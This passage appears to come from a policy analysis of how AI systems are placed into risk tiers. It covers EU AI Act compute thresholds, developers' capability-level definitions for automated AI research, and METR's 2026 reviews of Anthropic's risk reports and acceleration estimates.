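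Griffiths and colleagues conclude that inspecting every hospital trust in turn, or choosing trusts at random, may be better than targeting inspections badly. AI authorities have more to gain from targeting, because serious harm is probably much rarer among AI systems than poor care was among hospitals. They could test whether their tiers help by reserving some inspections for randomly chosen systems inside and outside the high tier. If 20% of high-risk systems and 10% of others had serious faults, about 200 inspections in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The authority would know how many systems it had inspected, and the result would not depend on which failures the press had reported.

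## Compute thresholds and capability levels for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than by a list of uses, because the same model may write code, mark essays and answer medical questions. The Act defines "systemic risk" as the risk of large-scale harm from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

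There is no agreed test for high-impact capabilities, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). In their own safety policies, AI companies instead describe a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then judge whether a model has it.

### Counting the operations

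An assessor can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The first method uses a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. During training, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold of 10^25.

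The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed it reached. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of their maximum, they pass the threshold after 29 days.

Assessors with the same records should seldom disagree about whether a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, and far less often than they would about any other tier in the Act. If each estimate is within 30% of the true figure, two assessors can reach different answers only for models trained with between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 operations. Training compute varies widely between models, and if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 10^27 operations, fewer than 7% would fall in that range.

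The remaining disagreements would mostly be about what to count. The Act's preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. It does not mention the compute used to train a larger model whose answers the assessed model learned from. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an assessor who put the full number into the formula would get a figure several times too high. Outsiders often don't know the number of parameters or training tokens, and have to guess the compute from a company's supply of chips.

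### Rebutting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier. This is stricter than the Article 6(3) exemption for high-risk systems, which a provider can claim without approval.

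The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of business users. Designations and rebuttals both leave room for judgment, and assessors would probably agree less about them than about a model's training compute. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of successful rebuttals, so outsiders couldn't calculate from the published list how often the threshold is overridden.

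### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and the link weakens as developers learn to get more from each operation. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which training becomes three times as efficient every year and leading developers also use three times as much compute every year.

| Years after the threshold was set | Compute needed for the original capability | Compute of the leading models |
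|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

To keep the threshold at a constant level of danger, legislators would lower it, following the middle column. But the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it, following the last column. After two years the two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of 81, so critics can agree that the current number is out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26, which would put Llama 3.1 below the threshold in California and above it in the EU.

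AI capability can improve faster without a matching change in compute. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. The estimate comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the change.

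Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without any more training compute, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A model may solve a problem that it would almost always fail in one try if it makes 1,000 attempts and a checking program keeps one that works.

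The threshold can be defended on the grounds that it only has to be a simple first filter. A provider can calculate the figure before training ends, when nobody can yet test the final model, and has little room to dispute it. The filter can include some harmless models because their providers can try to rebut the presumption. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is more serious. Its provider has no compute figure that obliges it to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model itself.

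That defence is reasonable if the Commission keeps updating the threshold. It can do so, or add other indicators, by delegated act, but no change to the figure appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

### How developers define a capability level

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each. All three policies cover biological and chemical weapons. They also cover AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Their definitions of this research capability differ considerably. The table gives Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

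| Developer | Level | Reached when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation |
| OpenAI | High | The effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
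| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

If each company found that AI had doubled the company's rate of progress, Anthropic's level would be reached, but OpenAI's critical level would not be reached on the evidence of speed alone. Whether Google DeepMind's level was reached would depend on the meaning of "substantially". The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's research levels as not reached. This does not show that Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's, because the levels measure different things.

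The developer's own staff decide whether a model has reached a capability level. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the leadership. OpenAI has two levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical", according to *AI and Biological Risk*. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. Anthropic's current policy has separate thresholds for helping to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and for helping to develop novel ones.

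Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set required safeguards for numbered AI Safety Levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and instead publishes long risk reports that argue the case. It also separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The levels therefore depend more on judgment than before and bind the company less firmly.

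The definitions also change often. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes, so anyone comparing it with the February report has to check whether both use the same thresholds.

### What doubling means

Anthropic's test for doubled progress requires the company to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

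The doubling refers to the pace of AI progress, which is harder to double than a researcher's output. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed must match two normal years, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and the compute for their experiments matter equally in finding efficiency gains. Under that assumption, tripling the pace of those gains takes about nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. By the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

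An assessor who mistook staff productivity for the company's overall pace would place the company over the threshold far too early. The mistake is easy to make because staff notice their own productivity more readily than the company's pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its staff also disagree about how to convert one measure into the other. Kwa, a METR researcher, built a model of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and notes that others at METR dispute its assumptions.

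### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has checked Anthropic's judgment on this threshold more than once. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR judged the case inadequate and objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. An assessor can accept a rating but find the case for it weak, and a kappa calculated from the ratings would not reflect that objection.

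The August report covered models up to mid-July. According to Brinsa, the public version reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. They also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by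 then. The two organisations disagreed more about how to describe the models' capability level to the public than about the level itself.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, its researchers interviewed staff and examined training metrics and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not use those models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

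The benchmark evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On those figures alone, the true ratio is about as likely to be above two as below it. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

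The estimate also depends on which models the assessor can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card implied a figure of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The baseline matters too, because Anthropic's progress was rather slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

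Assessors can also disagree about what caused a speed-up. METR thought that factors other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026. If progress has exactly doubled, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8 times the old rate, and an assessor who counted only AI's part would say that the threshold had not been reached. Under Anthropic's wording, it only has to be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which is a much easier condition to meet.

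### A level reached by expectation

Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner, and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

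| Date in 2026 | Assessor | Subject | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | Models up to July | Less than double |
| 14 August | Anthropic, private report | Models up to July | Just under double, plausibly more |
| 5 November | METR | Models up to July | Plausibly over the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress up to October | About double |
| 6 November | Cotra | METR's public findings | Over the threshold |
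| 9 November | Anthropic, system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not over the threshold, uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, securities filing | Expected progress | Over the threshold |

Most of these judgments are compatible because they concern different things. Only the first three assess the same models over the same period. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, and was judging progress several months after the models in the August report. Calculating agreement across all seven rows would mainly measure how quickly the subject changed.

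Allowing a level to depend on expectations is sensible, since a company that waits for proof of an acceleration from benchmarks will learn of it late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But expectations are hard for a second assessor to check, and informed people can hold very different ones. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On that forecast, the threshold would have been a long way off.

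### Levels assigned as a precaution

Developers sometimes apply a higher level because they cannot rule out a capability. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the lower set of safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4 for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model that month with the stricter safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model had the capability. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

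Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August report, acted as though the chemical and biological threshold had been crossed. Uncertainty also led the company to choose a risk rating of "low" rather than "very low".

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the 9% cut-off calculated for high-risk systems applies here too. Ten models that each have a 15% chance of having the dangerous capability would all belong at the higher level, although only one or two would be expected to have it. Later finding that eight of the ten were harmless would not show that the developer was wrong to place them there. Developers should therefore record "reached" and "not ruled out" as separate results.

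As models improve and pass nearly every test, the tests can no longer show that a capability is missing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have reached this point, which has made the company less confident in its rating of that risk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It may be prudent for developers to respond by moving every new model to the higher capability level, but the level would then no longer separate one new model from another.

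A precautionary level protects people only if its safeguards work. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The models were officially at the stricter level throughout that period.

### What a second assessor can and can't establish

METR's reviews show that a developer and an outside assessor can describe the same evidence differently, and that differences arise near the cut-off, in the choice of baseline and in the weight given to forecasts. The reviews can't establish how often assessors disagree, because they cover one company that invited the scrutiny, and METR chose neither the company nor the occasion at random.

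The terms of a review affect what the public sees. For its October 2026 review of another part of the August report, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. But if developers can veto reviews, the published ones may overstate how much reviewers agree with developers. The terms of the November reports were better because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected its findings.

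METR is more independent than a company grading its own model, but it still has some stake. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also starts from the developer's own analysis, as the reviewers of the German startups started from the models' labels, and seeing an earlier judgment first tends to raise agreement with it.

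The redactions are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, particularly if faster progress is the danger, but it means a third assessor can't classify the company from the same evidence. Anthropic also withheld the forecasts for future models, so readers can't check the evidence behind a determination that rests on expectations. A regulator could solve much of this by giving two or three assessors full access, having them reach their conclusions separately, and publishing only the levels they chose and the steps on which they disagreed.

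Even full access would not show whether a level predicts harm. No AI-assisted catastrophe has followed a model's release, but this could be because catastrophes are rare or because the safeguards at the higher level have worked. Like the legal schemes, the policies do not state an expected rate of harm, so nobody could detect calibration drift.

The claim about speed is easier to test. If Anthropic stated how fast it expected its models to improve over the next year, on which benchmarks and with what probability, outsiders could compare the forecast with the scores a year later. Zinner points out that the November filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Even an accurate forecast would show only that the company can tell when its research is speeding up, not whether faster research leads to more harm.
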